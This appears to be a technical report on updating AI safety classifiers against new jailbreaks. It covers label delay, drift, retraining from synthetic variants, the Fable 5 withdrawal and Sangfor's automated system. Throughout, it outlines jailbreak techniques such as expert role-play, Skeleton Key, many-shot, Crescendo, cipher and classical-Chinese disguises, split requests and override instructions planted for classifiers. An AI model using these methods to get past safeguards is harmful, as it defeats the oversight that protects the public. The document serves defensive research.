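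OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner. When the company launches a model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts that policy as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI reports that a model that reads a policy for every item can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it takes a lot of time and compute. In some recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

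The main test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) required models to apply several policies at once and counted an answer only if it was right on every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. These scores look low because the test was strict. If there were five policies and mistakes on them were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each.

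OpenAI saves compute by using small, fast classifiers to choose which text Safety Reasoner examines. If a jailbreak gets past the fast classifier, editing Safety Reasoner's policy will not stop it. For biology, the fast classifier only detects the topic, and Safety Reasoner judges whether the text is harmful. This should make the fast classifier harder to fool, but a request that replaces every biological term with a harmless word might still get through.

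An attacker might also put instructions to the classifier in the text it is judging. OpenAI tested whether its models would follow their original instructions when a user's message tried to override them. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model followed its original instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the general-purpose model it was built from. The test used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI does not recommend, so the results may differ when the models classify text.

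*Lattice* (2026) describes a system that looks for gaps in its coverage, updates its own policies and goes back to the previous version if performance drops. Ming and colleagues point out that the system relies on another classifier to find the gaps, so it will not correct for attacks that this classifier also misses.

### Suspending accounts and restricting access

Suspending an account can stop an attack before anyone knows how to train a classifier to detect it. If only one person uses a jailbreak, suspension may end the harm, at least until that person opens another account. It does little against a public jailbreak, which thousands of people can use. A mistaken suspension also blocks all of an innocent user's requests, so someone should normally read the conversations first.

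A company can instead limit a risky model or capability to people it has vetted. This protects against attacks by everyone else, but it is quick only if the company has already done the vetting. An attacker can also get around the restriction by stealing an approved user's access key, so Anthropic has vendors watch for leaked keys.

Restricting who can use a model can also let it return to service sooner. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the US government stopped access to both models in June 2026, then let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again several days before Fable 5 returned.

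### Withdrawing Fable 5

Withdrawal stops every attack on a model, along with all legitimate use. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own posts give the following dates and times (US Eastern):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells US officials about the bypass its researchers found |
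| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

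The government cited national security. According to Bove, it feared that hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards. Nolan (2026) adds that media reports mentioned concern about unauthorised Chinese access. The order gave no details of the threat, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that Amodei had declined, according to SiliconANGLE. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions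 of people.

Anthropic and the government also disagreed about how severe the bypass was. Since less capable models could produce the same results, it would score close to zero for capability gain on Anthropic's scale. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But an administration official said that Mythos had set a new bar and that other models did not pose the same threat. This suggests that the government was worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed more badly, while Anthropic was judging what the bypass had produced. Anthropic published its scale after this dispute, and the scale's emphasis on capability gain favours the company's position.

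If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop anyone who wanted those results, because other models remained available. But it did protect against any worse jailbreak of Fable 5 that nobody had reported yet.

The new classifier was ready 18 days after the order, which is longer than the 1 to 10 days in Anthropic's faster tier. Those 18 days included a review with the government and Amazon, so they don't show how long the retraining took. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they considered both extraordinarily strong.

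### The cost of a wide safety margin

The new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, on top of Fable 5's already wide safety margin. The margin is partly a stopgap prepared in advance. If a minor jailbreak lowers the classifier's risk scores slightly, the probably harmless requests in the margin get through first. More dangerous requests should still be blocked, which gives the company time to respond. Anthropic believes that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June were minor in this sense.

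The blocking seems to cause little disruption on average. Tech Jack Solutions cites early Anthropic data showing that Fable 5 switched to a less capable model in fewer than 5% of sessions. But the switches were concentrated in certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

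At launch, the margin covered almost everything in biology. In its own tests, Anthropic found that the retrained classifier of 7 August cut biology-related switches by about 85%, while still generally catching harmful requests and professional research that could be misused. Most of the earlier switches had therefore been for requests the company was willing to allow. Anthropic had accepted this because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months.

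## Getting labels, and what late or missing labels do

A stopgap has to work until the company has enough trusted labels to retrain the classifier. Until the labels arrive, the company also has trouble telling how well its current classifier works. If some labels never arrive, its measurements can be badly wrong.

### Where label lag comes from

A suspicious conversation waits in a queue until somebody reads it. If two readers disagree, a third may have to decide. Some conversations need a specialist, such as a chemist, and a few raise a question that the company's rules don't answer. The table uses invented numbers and multiplies the time each step takes by the share of conversations that need it:

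| Step | Time when needed | Conversations that need it | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing | 1 day | 100% | 1 day |
| Reading | 10 minutes | 100% | Under 0.01 days |
| Settling a disagreement | 1 day | 20% | 0.2 days |
| Expert review | 5 days | 10% | 0.5 days |
| Policy decision | 20 days | 2% | 0.4 days |

The average label takes about 2.1 days, but a conversation that needs every step takes 27 days. New attacks are more likely than familiar ones to divide readers or fall outside the rules. A company that wants to know its label lag for new attacks should therefore measure it on those attacks alone.

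Reading takes so little of the total time that faster readers would hardly help. The time needed to clear a queue depends on spare capacity. If reviewers can handle 100 conversations a day and 90 arrive, a burst of 500 extra conversations takes 500 ÷ (100 − 90) = 50 days to clear. With a capacity of 140 a day, it takes 10 days. If the burst consists of near-copies of one jailbreak, staff can group them and read only a few.

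Policy decisions are the slowest step in this example, and Anthropic's rewrite of its biology rules suggests that they can take weeks. Meanwhile, staff can label the clear cases, train on those and keep the disputed ones out of the training data until someone decides.

### People, language models and both

A language model can label a conversation in seconds. Sangfor's figures for automated updates suggest that this can save a lot of time, but they include training as well as labelling.

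The accuracy of people and language models is harder to compare because their results come from different tasks. The language model results include an accuracy of roughly 86% per policy for gpt-oss-safeguard.

Suppose a company has 1,000 suspicious conversations to label. People get 95% right and need ten minutes for each, and a language model gets 86% right. In a mixed scheme, a second model labels the same conversations and people settle the disagreements. Suppose the models disagree about 200, which include 110 of the first model's 140 mistakes:

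| Labelled by | Human reading time | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 167 hours | 50 |
| One language model | None | 140 |
| Two models, with people settling disagreements | 33 hours | 40 |

The mixed scheme does best here, but 30 of its 40 wrong labels come from conversations that both models mislabelled. A new jailbreak could easily be among them, particularly if the labelling models resemble the model it was written to attack. People should therefore also read a random sample of the conversations on which the models agree.

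Machine-generated labels can do harm if the classifier treats them like verified ones. *DT-GOL* (Wang and You, 2026) tested a system that guesses labels before the true ones arrive, partly by looking at similar examples, without using a language model. A main model learns only from true labels, while a temporary copy also learns from the guesses and is thrown away after each prediction.

The full system averaged 72.5% accuracy on ten real datasets. It averaged 70.2% without the guessed labels and 68.7% with a single model instead of the separate pair. The guesses helped only when the system kept them apart from the true labels. The datasets covered subjects such as credit and medicine, so the size of the effect may not carry over to jailbreaks.

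### Spending a small labelling budget

Even a fast labelling process will cover only a tiny part of the traffic, so the company has to choose what to label.

One approach is uncertainty sampling, which picks the requests closest to the threshold. This works well for refining a boundary the classifier has roughly right, but it misses attacks that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

Late labels also make the approach wasteful. In *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022) point out that the classifier stays uncertain about a region until the labels come back, so it keeps requesting labels for more examples from that region. A team waiting for a chemist's opinion on one prompt could send the chemist forty paraphrases of it.

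One method guesses each pending label from the three nearest labelled examples, giving recent ones more weight, before choosing what to label next. It consistently beat the best earlier method. On three of the datasets, labelling 25% of the items gave nearly the same accuracy as labelling them all.

Another approach is to group similar conversations and read a few from each group that didn't appear in older traffic. This can reveal a public jailbreak quickly, because its copies form a group. It usually misses an attack that one person uses sparingly, and harmful requests that look like ordinary ones.

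Some of the labelling budget should always go to conversations chosen at random. Gomes and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Žliobaitė and others, list three conditions for choosing what to label while the data changes: the budget must last, the selection must allow for changes anywhere in the data, and the labelled items must preserve the mix of incoming ones. Random sampling meets the last condition, which is broken by choosing uncertain requests or new groups. It also leaves every kind of request eligible, including those that the classifier scored as safe or the staff thought looked safe.

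A random sample is still a poor way to find rare attacks. If an attack makes up a share *m* of traffic, the chance that *n* random conversations include none of it is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one example of an attack, the number of requests reviewed, *n*, has to be about 3 ÷ *m*, where *m* is the attack's share of all requests. If the attack makes up one request in 10,000, that means about 30,000 reviews.

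A window of items is more likely to miss a rare class when its examples arrive in bursts. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) simulated rare classes that made up about 8% of items but arrived in bursts. A window of 60 items contained no example of a given class 57.6% of the time. If the same share had arrived independently, this would have happened less than 1% of the time. A company should therefore spread its random reviews over every day of the month instead of doing them all in one week.

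The rest of the budget can vary. Castellani and colleagues quadrupled the labelling rate after detecting a change, then cut it to half the normal rate until the total was back on budget. In their tests, accuracy rose considerably without any extra labels. For a team that normally reviews 100 conversations a day, this schedule could mean 400 a day for five days and 50 a day for the next 30, which still totals 3,500 over 35 days. The team should keep the random part of its reviews at the normal rate throughout, or the later cut will leave too few random reviews to notice the next change.

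### Delay compared with the speed of drift

A ten-day delay matters much more if requests change completely within a week than if they change over a year. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, express this as

delay-to-drift ratio = label delay ÷ drift period,

where the drift period is the time a new pattern takes to replace the old one. They tested ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2. For a drift period of 30 days, those ratios mean labels that arrive 7.5, 30 and 60 days late. Suppose the new pattern's share of traffic rises steadily from nothing on day 0 to 100% on day 30:

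| Label delay | Ratio | First labels from the new pattern arrive | New pattern's share of traffic that day | All arriving labels are from the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 days | 0.25 | Day 7.5 | 25% | From day 37.5 |
| 30 days | 1 | Day 30 | 100% | From day 60 |
| 60 days | 2 | Day 60 | 100% | From day 90 |

With a 7.5-day delay, the classifier starts learning the new pattern while three-quarters of the traffic still follows the old one. With a 60-day delay, it gets its first example of the new pattern a month after the old one has disappeared.

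Awad and Sengar ran 15 learning methods on six artificial streams of 100,000 items. In the streams with gradual drift, the change took 10,000 items, and labels arrived 2,500, 10,000 or 20,000 items late, giving ratios of delay to drift length of 0.25, 1 and 2. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it recognised both the rare class and the common one. On all six streams, the scores for predictions made when items arrived fell as the ratio grew. The only consistent exception was one method that improved slightly at 0.25 before getting worse.

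The updated classifier also scored each waiting item again shortly before its label arrived. At a ratio of 2, this raised performance scores by about 0.10 to 0.14, recovering most of the loss caused by the delay. In a safety classifier, a second score comes too late to block an answer already given, but the company could use it to find past misuse and suspend accounts.

The experiment does not establish that the ratio itself determines the loss. Three of the streams changed abruptly, which makes the ratio very large at every delay tested. If the ratio alone mattered, results on those streams should have been much worse than on the gradual ones at the shortest delay, but Awad and Sengar saw no clear difference. Longer delays also postponed the first labels in each stream, which may explain part of the loss.

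Results on six real datasets were more mixed. On data about forest types, with 45 detected changes, several methods lost more than half their score when labels were late by 1% of the stream's length. On data about insects, with 74 detected changes, the same relative delay made almost no difference. The number of changes was therefore a poor predictor of how much late labels lowered scores. Awad and Sengar attribute the difference to how far each change moved the boundary between the classes.

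Labeling is also less urgent for a new way of disguising harmful requests if the classifier already blocks it. A jailbreak that works and spreads overnight has a drift period close to zero, so its labels will arrive late with any realistic labeling delay. The ratio is more useful for planning around gradual changes, such as a slow shift in how people ask for help with code.

### Why error alarms stay silent

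Many drift detectors monitor the classifier's error rate, which they can calculate only from true labels. If labels take ten days to arrive, every label received in the first ten days of a new attack is for a request made before the attack began. During that time, the attack doesn't affect the measured error rate, no matter how many of its requests the classifier misses.

Wang and You call this period the "blind adaptation zone". A classifier that keeps training during this period learns from examples of the old pattern. They compared seven methods on an artificial stream with a known change. Their own method and an older one, OVFM, both averaged 63.9% accuracy in the blind zone, but OVFM's accuracy fell by as much as 21.3 percentage points from its earlier level, compared with 12.7 for theirs. Both methods use the features of incoming items, which are available before any labels arrive.

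Adapting without labels can backfire. IWMS, a method designed for late labels, did worse overall than FOBOS, a classical method that assumes labels arrive immediately. Wang and You suggest that waiting for labels was more effective than adapting without them.

Castellani and colleagues tested how many labels an error-based detector needs. On the dataset they report, ADWIN, a popular detector, performed well only when people labelled more than 25% of items and each label arrived fewer than 200 items later. No AI company could have people label that much of its traffic. With fewer labels or longer delays, ADWIN missed the change or raised the alarm after the classifier had already recovered.

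They switched to a detector that looks only at the inputs, and it detected the changes promptly. But they had created the changes by corrupting the most informative features, which made them easier for such a detector to catch. It would have much more trouble detecting distillation requests. If nobody discovers an attack, its labels never arrive, and an alarm based on errors never goes off.

### When missing labels distort the figures

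A delay that is the same for every request, whatever the classifier decided, only makes a measurement out of date. If every label takes ten days, today's false negative rate shows how the classifier performed ten days ago. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria with an average delay of 25 items, the measured share of harmful items caught was off by less than one percentage point.

The figures are biased if the classifier's verdict affects which requests get a label. Take the service from the first section, which receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Suppose every allowed request eventually gets a correct label, but nobody checks blocked ones. The company could then start auditing a random 10% of the blocked requests:

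| | True count | Labels without audits | Labels with audits | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 950 | 0 | 95 | 950 |
| Harmful, allowed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless, blocked | 9,990 | 0 | 999 | 9,990 |
| Harmless, allowed | 989,010 | 989,010 | 989,010 | 989,010 |
| **False negative rate** | 5% | 100% | 34% | 5% |
| **False positive rate** | 1% | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

Without audits, the classifier seems to miss every attack and never to block a harmless request. Adding the audited requests to the others helps, but the false negative rate is still far too high because the labels include all the missed attacks and only a tenth of the blocked ones. The correction is to count each audited request ten times, since it had a one-in-ten chance of selection. In general, each label gets a weight of

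1 ÷ (probability that this request would get a label).

Prati and de Faria simulated the same arrangement, with labels for all approved items and 10% of flagged ones. Without weighting, the estimated share of harmful items caught was too low by 43 percentage points on average. Weighting reduced the error to 3 points, although individual runs varied considerably. On 284,807 real card transactions with simulated audits, weighting reduced the error from about 43 points to less than one.

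The weights work only if they use the correct probability that each item was picked for review. In another simulation, auditors picked 30% of the flagged items that were harmful and 5% of those that were harmless, but the calculation used a probability based only on the classifier's decision. As a result, the estimated share of harmful items caught was 23 percentage points too high. Staff who pick out blocked requests that look interesting would cause the same problem, so those reviews should be left out of the estimate.

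The table also depends on labels for almost a million allowed requests, which no company could afford. A random sample of 10,000 of them would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 50 missed attacks. If it included exactly one, the company would estimate about 99 missed attacks and a false negative rate of 9%, and if it included none, both estimates would be zero. The method is right on average, but any single month's figure could be far off.

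If most missed attacks score fairly high, the estimate varies less when the company audits high-scoring allowed requests at a higher rate and gives each one a correspondingly smaller weight. The company still has to audit some low-scoring requests, because a new attack may score like ordinary traffic.

User reports can bias the figures the other way. If 500 customers complain about wrongly blocked requests and nobody reports a successful jailbreak, the labels show 500 false positives and no false negatives. The classifier looks too strict even if it misses half of all attacks.

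Using the classifier's own scores in place of missing labels can greatly overstate its performance. When Prati and de Faria did this on the card transactions, they estimated an F1 score of 0.95, but the true score was 0.012. The classifier had flagged huge numbers of genuine transactions, and the estimate counted most of them as fraud. After they adjusted the scores to match the labels that had arrived, the estimate fell to 0.011. The adjustment worked less well when they added delays, underestimating the share of fraud caught by 14 points.

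Labelling delays can bias the data if they depend on the label. Suspected weapons requests may wait a week for a chemist to label them while harmless ones get a label the same day, so the most recent labelled data will contain too few harmful requests. Prati and de Faria simulated both a similar difference in delay and missing labels, and their correction removed only 79% of the error.

### What theory promises when labels are late

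Online learning theory studies algorithms that make a prediction, learn the right answer and update before the next prediction. It measures them by regret, which for a classifier can be the number of mistakes it makes minus the number that the best single unchanging classifier would have made on the same requests. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extend a 2002 result by Weinberger and Ordentlich. If every label arrives *τ* requests late, then over *n* requests

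expected regret ≤ (*τ* + 1) × *f*(*n* ÷ (*τ* + 1)),

where *f*(*n*) is the bound for the same algorithm without delay.

The proof uses *τ* + 1 copies of the algorithm, which take turns handling requests. The label for a copy's previous request arrives before its next turn, so each copy works as if there were no delay. However, each copy handles only *n* ÷ (*τ* + 1) requests and learns nothing from the other copies.

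This means the algorithm's average number of mistakes per request will eventually be almost as low as the best fixed classifier's, but a delay makes this take longer. For a typical bound, *f*(*n*) = √*n*, the formula becomes √((*τ* + 1) × *n*). If the data instead come from a fixed random process, a delay only adds to the regret rather than multiplying it.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day for a year and its labels arrive ten days late. The delay raises the bound on extra mistakes from about 19,000 (√*n*) to about 60 million, or 17% of all requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that allowed everything would be wrong only 0.1% of the time and would still meet this bound, so at this scale the guarantee is almost no evidence of safety.

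The regret bound is even less useful against an attacker who adapts. It holds even if an adversary chooses the requests, but it compares the algorithm only with fixed classifiers. An attacker who changes methods after every block can make all fixed classifiers do badly, so an algorithm could have low regret and still let through thousands of attacks. The comparison also assumes that every classifier would receive the same requests, although the attacker would have sent different ones to a different classifier.

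Joulani and colleagues also assume that the delay does not depend on the prediction, but for jailbreaks it usually does. A blocked attack appears in a log of blocked requests, which staff can review the same day, while a successful one may go undiscovered for months.

### Labels that should wait

Early labels can be wrong, so faster labelling is not always better. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how card companies' investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and label their recent transactions as fraudulent or genuine. They can check only a few cards a day. All other transactions remain unlabelled until a cardholder disputes one or until enough time has passed, perhaps a month, for the company to treat them as genuine. Some of the transactions treated as genuine are frauds that nobody noticed.

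*Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that cardholders are slow to report fraud because they must first notice it and then file a dispute with their bank. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay on a real system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. Labelling every unblocked card as genuine after one day would therefore have mislabelled 70% of the defrauded ones.

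An investigator's "fraud" label is reliable immediately, but a "genuine" label given because nobody has reported fraud becomes reliable only with time. The same is true of the early "harmless" labels in the malware study.

A company can use both recent and delayed labels without treating them alike. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, trained one classifier on investigators' recent labels and another on the delayed ones, then averaged their scores. A substantially larger share of the resulting alerts were real frauds than when they pooled all the labels. The few recent labels have little influence when they are pooled with the rest. But a classifier trained only on the recent labels may do badly on ordinary transactions, because the investigators had looked only at suspicious cards.

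An AI company could similarly train on confirmed jailbreaks at once and wait before labelling similar-looking conversations "harmless". Waiting helps only if new evidence arrives. Cardholders provide that evidence when they report fraud, but an AI company has no equivalent source and has to produce the evidence itself. For instance, it could rescore the conversations with a newer offline classifier or compare them with jailbreaks published since. It has to finish this work before it deletes the conversations.

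## Retraining from a few confirmed attacks and releasing the result

Staff often have only a few confirmed examples of a new attack. A classifier trained on those alone may learn one person's wording and miss the same trick in other words. Developers can add synthetic variants, machine-written examples modelled on the observed attacks, to the training data. They have to test the retrained classifier before releasing it, because learning to block one attack can make it block harmless requests or miss attacks it used to catch.

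### From one example to a thousand

Suppose staff have confirmed a jailbreak in which the user asks an AI model to play a retired chemist who explains how to make a nerve agent. A developer can turn this prompt into training data in six steps:

1. A language model summarises the method: an expert character gives instructions that the AI model would otherwise refuse to give.
2. The language model applies the method to other harmful questions, such as how to build a bomb.
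3. It varies the characters, the length and the language of the prompts.
4. It writes similar role-plays around harmless questions, such as how soap works, and labels them "allowed".
5. A person or another model checks the labels and discards prompts that no longer fit them.
6. The developer mixes the new examples with older attacks and ordinary requests, then trains the classifier.

Without the fourth step, the classifier could learn that role-play itself is harmful. Sangfor's classifier had this fault before its first automated update, when it blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts in one test.

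The first step can also go wrong. If the jailbreak worked because of its odd formatting but the summary mentions only the role-play, all thousand variants may lack that formatting. Staff can check for this by trying some of the variants on the AI model.

### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defence could learn from one successful example of each attack. They used six attack strategies, and altered each one to imitate an attacker who adapts after being blocked:

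| Strategy | Method | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An AI model keeps rewriting the request until it works | Also translates or misspells words and adds random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
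| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with a Caesar cipher or character codes | Uses Morse code |

For each strategy, a language model wrote 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then tried five defences. The first trained Meta's Llama Guard 2 further on the variants, and the second trained a much simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The third showed Llama Guard the five most similar examples alongside each request. The fourth used pattern rules written by a language model, and the fifth added text to each user's prompt to neutralise the attack.

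Further training of Llama Guard worked best. On average across three AI models, it cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 240-fold and that of the altered versions more than 15-fold. Pattern rules cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 15-fold, but they did much worse on the altered versions.

Refusals of ordinary WildChat prompts rose only slightly, but the researchers had used WildChat prompts in training as examples of harmless prompts, so the rise could be larger on other traffic.

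Most of the benefit came from the variety of examples. With no variants, the retrained Llama Guard let through 12% of attacks, averaged over the original and altered versions. With all the variants, it let through about 1.3%. Repeating the observed attacks in place of the missing variants kept both training sets the same size. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest had a much smaller effect, cutting the attacks that got through by about 40%.

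The experiment assumes that the company can detect a successful attack after the user has received the answer. It therefore measures only what happens after an attack is discovered and doesn't cover attacks that nobody notices. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits misuse that takes many answers, because the company can fix the weakness before much harm builds up. A fix made afterwards comes too late if a single answer could cause a disaster.

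### Generating data from written rules

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* can produce training data before anyone has seen an attack. It starts with written rules that list restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.

A language model without the usual safety training writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and putting them inside known jailbreaks. They also give a language model descriptions of jailbreak methods and ask it to invent new attacks. Finally, they add harmless requests collected from contractors.

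After a rule change, developers can generate training data without waiting for users to supply examples. When a company decides to allow questions about lab results, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, it can add them to the permitted list and generate examples with the new label. For a new jailbreak, developers keep the same rules and add a description of the method.

In automated tests on jailbreak attempts kept out of training, the model refused more than 95% with these classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers also increased refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%.

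More training data cannot help a classifier whose input lacks the evidence it needs. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program, and others who got the AI model to answer in riddles. The input classifier received only the pieces, and the output classifier received a riddle without the question that explained it. Anthropic had to replace both with the exchange classifier. Red teamers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, at 0.009 per thousand attempts instead of 0.019.

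### How Sangfor's system starts an update

Sangfor's automated system, SESG, handles both new jailbreaks and new kinds of harm, and starts differently for each.

Staff collect new jailbreak methods from customers, red teams, research papers and security forums. They learn about new kinds of harm mainly from customers. A bank, for example, might report that the classifier is allowing requests for help with gambling.

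SESG also searches live traffic for unfamiliar subjects. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the average distance to the ten nearest training examples. It keeps conversations whose average distance is higher than that of 99% of the training examples, and groups similar ones together. Once a group has 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

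This search can find a new subject in ordinary wording, which alarms for strange text would miss. It would still have trouble detecting distillation requests that read like a student's mathematics questions. It would also miss a harm that only one person asks about, ten times in all, because those requests would never form a large enough group.

For each confirmed threat, staff supply at least 30 examples and a description of what separates harmful content from harmless content. For gambling, for example, coaching someone to bet or cheat is harmful, but discouraging gambling or studying it as a social problem is not. SESG currently handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it cannot learn attacks that build up over several turns.

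### Paired examples

For a jailbreak, a language model turns the examples into rewriting rules. For one technique, which disguises requests in classical Chinese, the rules included using old vocabulary and replacing direct terms with literary allusions. SESG applied the rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Each rewritten request kept its original label, so the classifier trained on harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise.

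A new category of harm, such as gambling, requires different pairs. SESG generates harmful requests in that category and harmless ones on the same subject. If the harmless examples were about cooking or travel, the classifier could score well by blocking everything that mentions gambling.

SESG writes about 4,000 examples for each threat, half of them harmless. It uses three language models, partly because a single model may refuse too many of the requests.

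Another language model checks every label against the boundary that staff described. The examples for a jailbreak must also cover all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm, and 20–30% of the harmless examples must be deliberately close to harmful. For a new harm, all the harmless examples must be close to harmful.

### Concentrating on the current classifier's mistakes

SESG next runs the current classifier on each new example eight times. It marks an example as hard if the classifier gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. It then adds all the hard examples and some of the easy ones to the training data.

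A classifier's mistakes on a given type of prompt are usually mostly of one kind, either missing harmful prompts or blocking harmless ones. Before its update, Sangfor's classifier missed 57% of harmful gambling requests, but on role-play it mainly blocked harmless prompts. Training only on hard examples would overcorrect and cause the opposite mistake. SESG therefore adds easy examples, equal to 50% of the hard ones for the class (harmful or harmless) that the classifier handles well and 25% for the other class.

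Suppose a batch has 1,600 hard harmful examples and 400 hard harmless ones. SESG adds 400 easy harmful examples and 200 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,600. The ratio of harmful to harmless falls from 4:1 to about 3.3:1.

Ming and colleagues compared this selection with others for gambling:

| Training examples for the new threat | Number | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
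|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original classifier) | 0 | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Whole batch | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| The 50% and 25% rates swapped | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| SESG's selection | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

Hard examples alone gave clearly worse results. SESG's selection did slightly better than the whole batch for gambling, but the two were almost equal for role-play. Its main advantage is needing about a third fewer new examples, which saves time in every later round that reuses them.

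### The release rule

After training, SESG tests the classifier on the new threat and on older ones. It uses the F1 score, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 90 on the new threat | Write new examples and train again |
| At least 95 on the new threat, with no older threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything else | Extra training, with heavier penalties for missed attacks than for false alarms |

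If the second attempt fails too, staff take over. Two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed the extra training, which raised the score for role-play from 93.5 to 98.4.

A classifier can have an F1 score of 95 and still have a high false positive rate. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, one that caught every harmful request and blocked 10% of the harmless ones would score just over 95. Releases should therefore also have to meet a limit on false positives in ordinary traffic.

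Another weakness of the 5-point allowance is that SESG compares each new version only with the current one. A classifier could lose 4 points on an old threat in each of six releases and end up 24 points worse without breaking the rule. Comparing each new version with the best score so far would prevent this. In practice, Sangfor's scores stayed nearly level. The classifier scored 96.7 on classical Chinese after the update for that threat and 96.2 five updates later.

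### Results and the comparison with AdaptiveGuard

Scores on the six threats ranged from 22 to 84 before the first update and from 96 to 99 after the last. The test requests came mostly from live traffic, and Sangfor excluded the examples that staff had supplied from the tests.

SESG's updates take 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of staff time. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours because staff labelled examples, trained the classifier, studied its mistakes and repeated the cycle, usually several times.

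Of the 15 threats between April and June 2026, the only one that SESG could not handle was in a language with little text available for training language models. An attacker who knew of this weakness could choose such a language.

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which relies on an automatic detector to find new attacks and is designed to update itself whenever a prompt is unusually far from its training data. The detector missed two of Sangfor's new harms, false claims about territory and misinformation that could cause physical injury, because the requests looked ordinary. AdaptiveGuard therefore never learned them and scored 19 and 70, while SESG scored 99 on both.

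The detector responded to the other four threats but marked only 20–60% of the examples as unusual. To give AdaptiveGuard the best chance, the researchers trained it on all the examples that SESG had generated. AdaptiveGuard sometimes adapted faster than SESG, but it scored 86 to 94, compared with 96 to 98 for SESG. Sangfor's researchers ran the comparison, using threats that had got past Sangfor's own product. On a public set of role-play attacks that SESG had not been trained on, AdaptiveGuard did slightly better, scoring 98.9 to SESG's 97.1.

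### When threats arrive faster than fixes

Before SESG, Sangfor's team could handle three or four new threats a month. The 15 threats in two months amount to 7.5 a month. If more threats arrive than the team can handle,

backlog after *m* months = (threats arriving per month − threats handled per month) × *m*.

For a team that handles 3.5 a month and takes them in order:

| Months | Threats waiting | Wait for the next arrival |
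|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.1 months |
| 3 | 12 | 3.4 months |
| 6 | 24 | 6.9 months |
| 12 | 48 | 13.7 months |

After the backlog has grown for a year, a new threat would wait more than 13 months for a fix that takes at most 90 hours. The formula for the mean exposure window does not work here because it assumes that each attack's examples go into the next training round. While the backlog keeps growing, the exposure window has no stable average.

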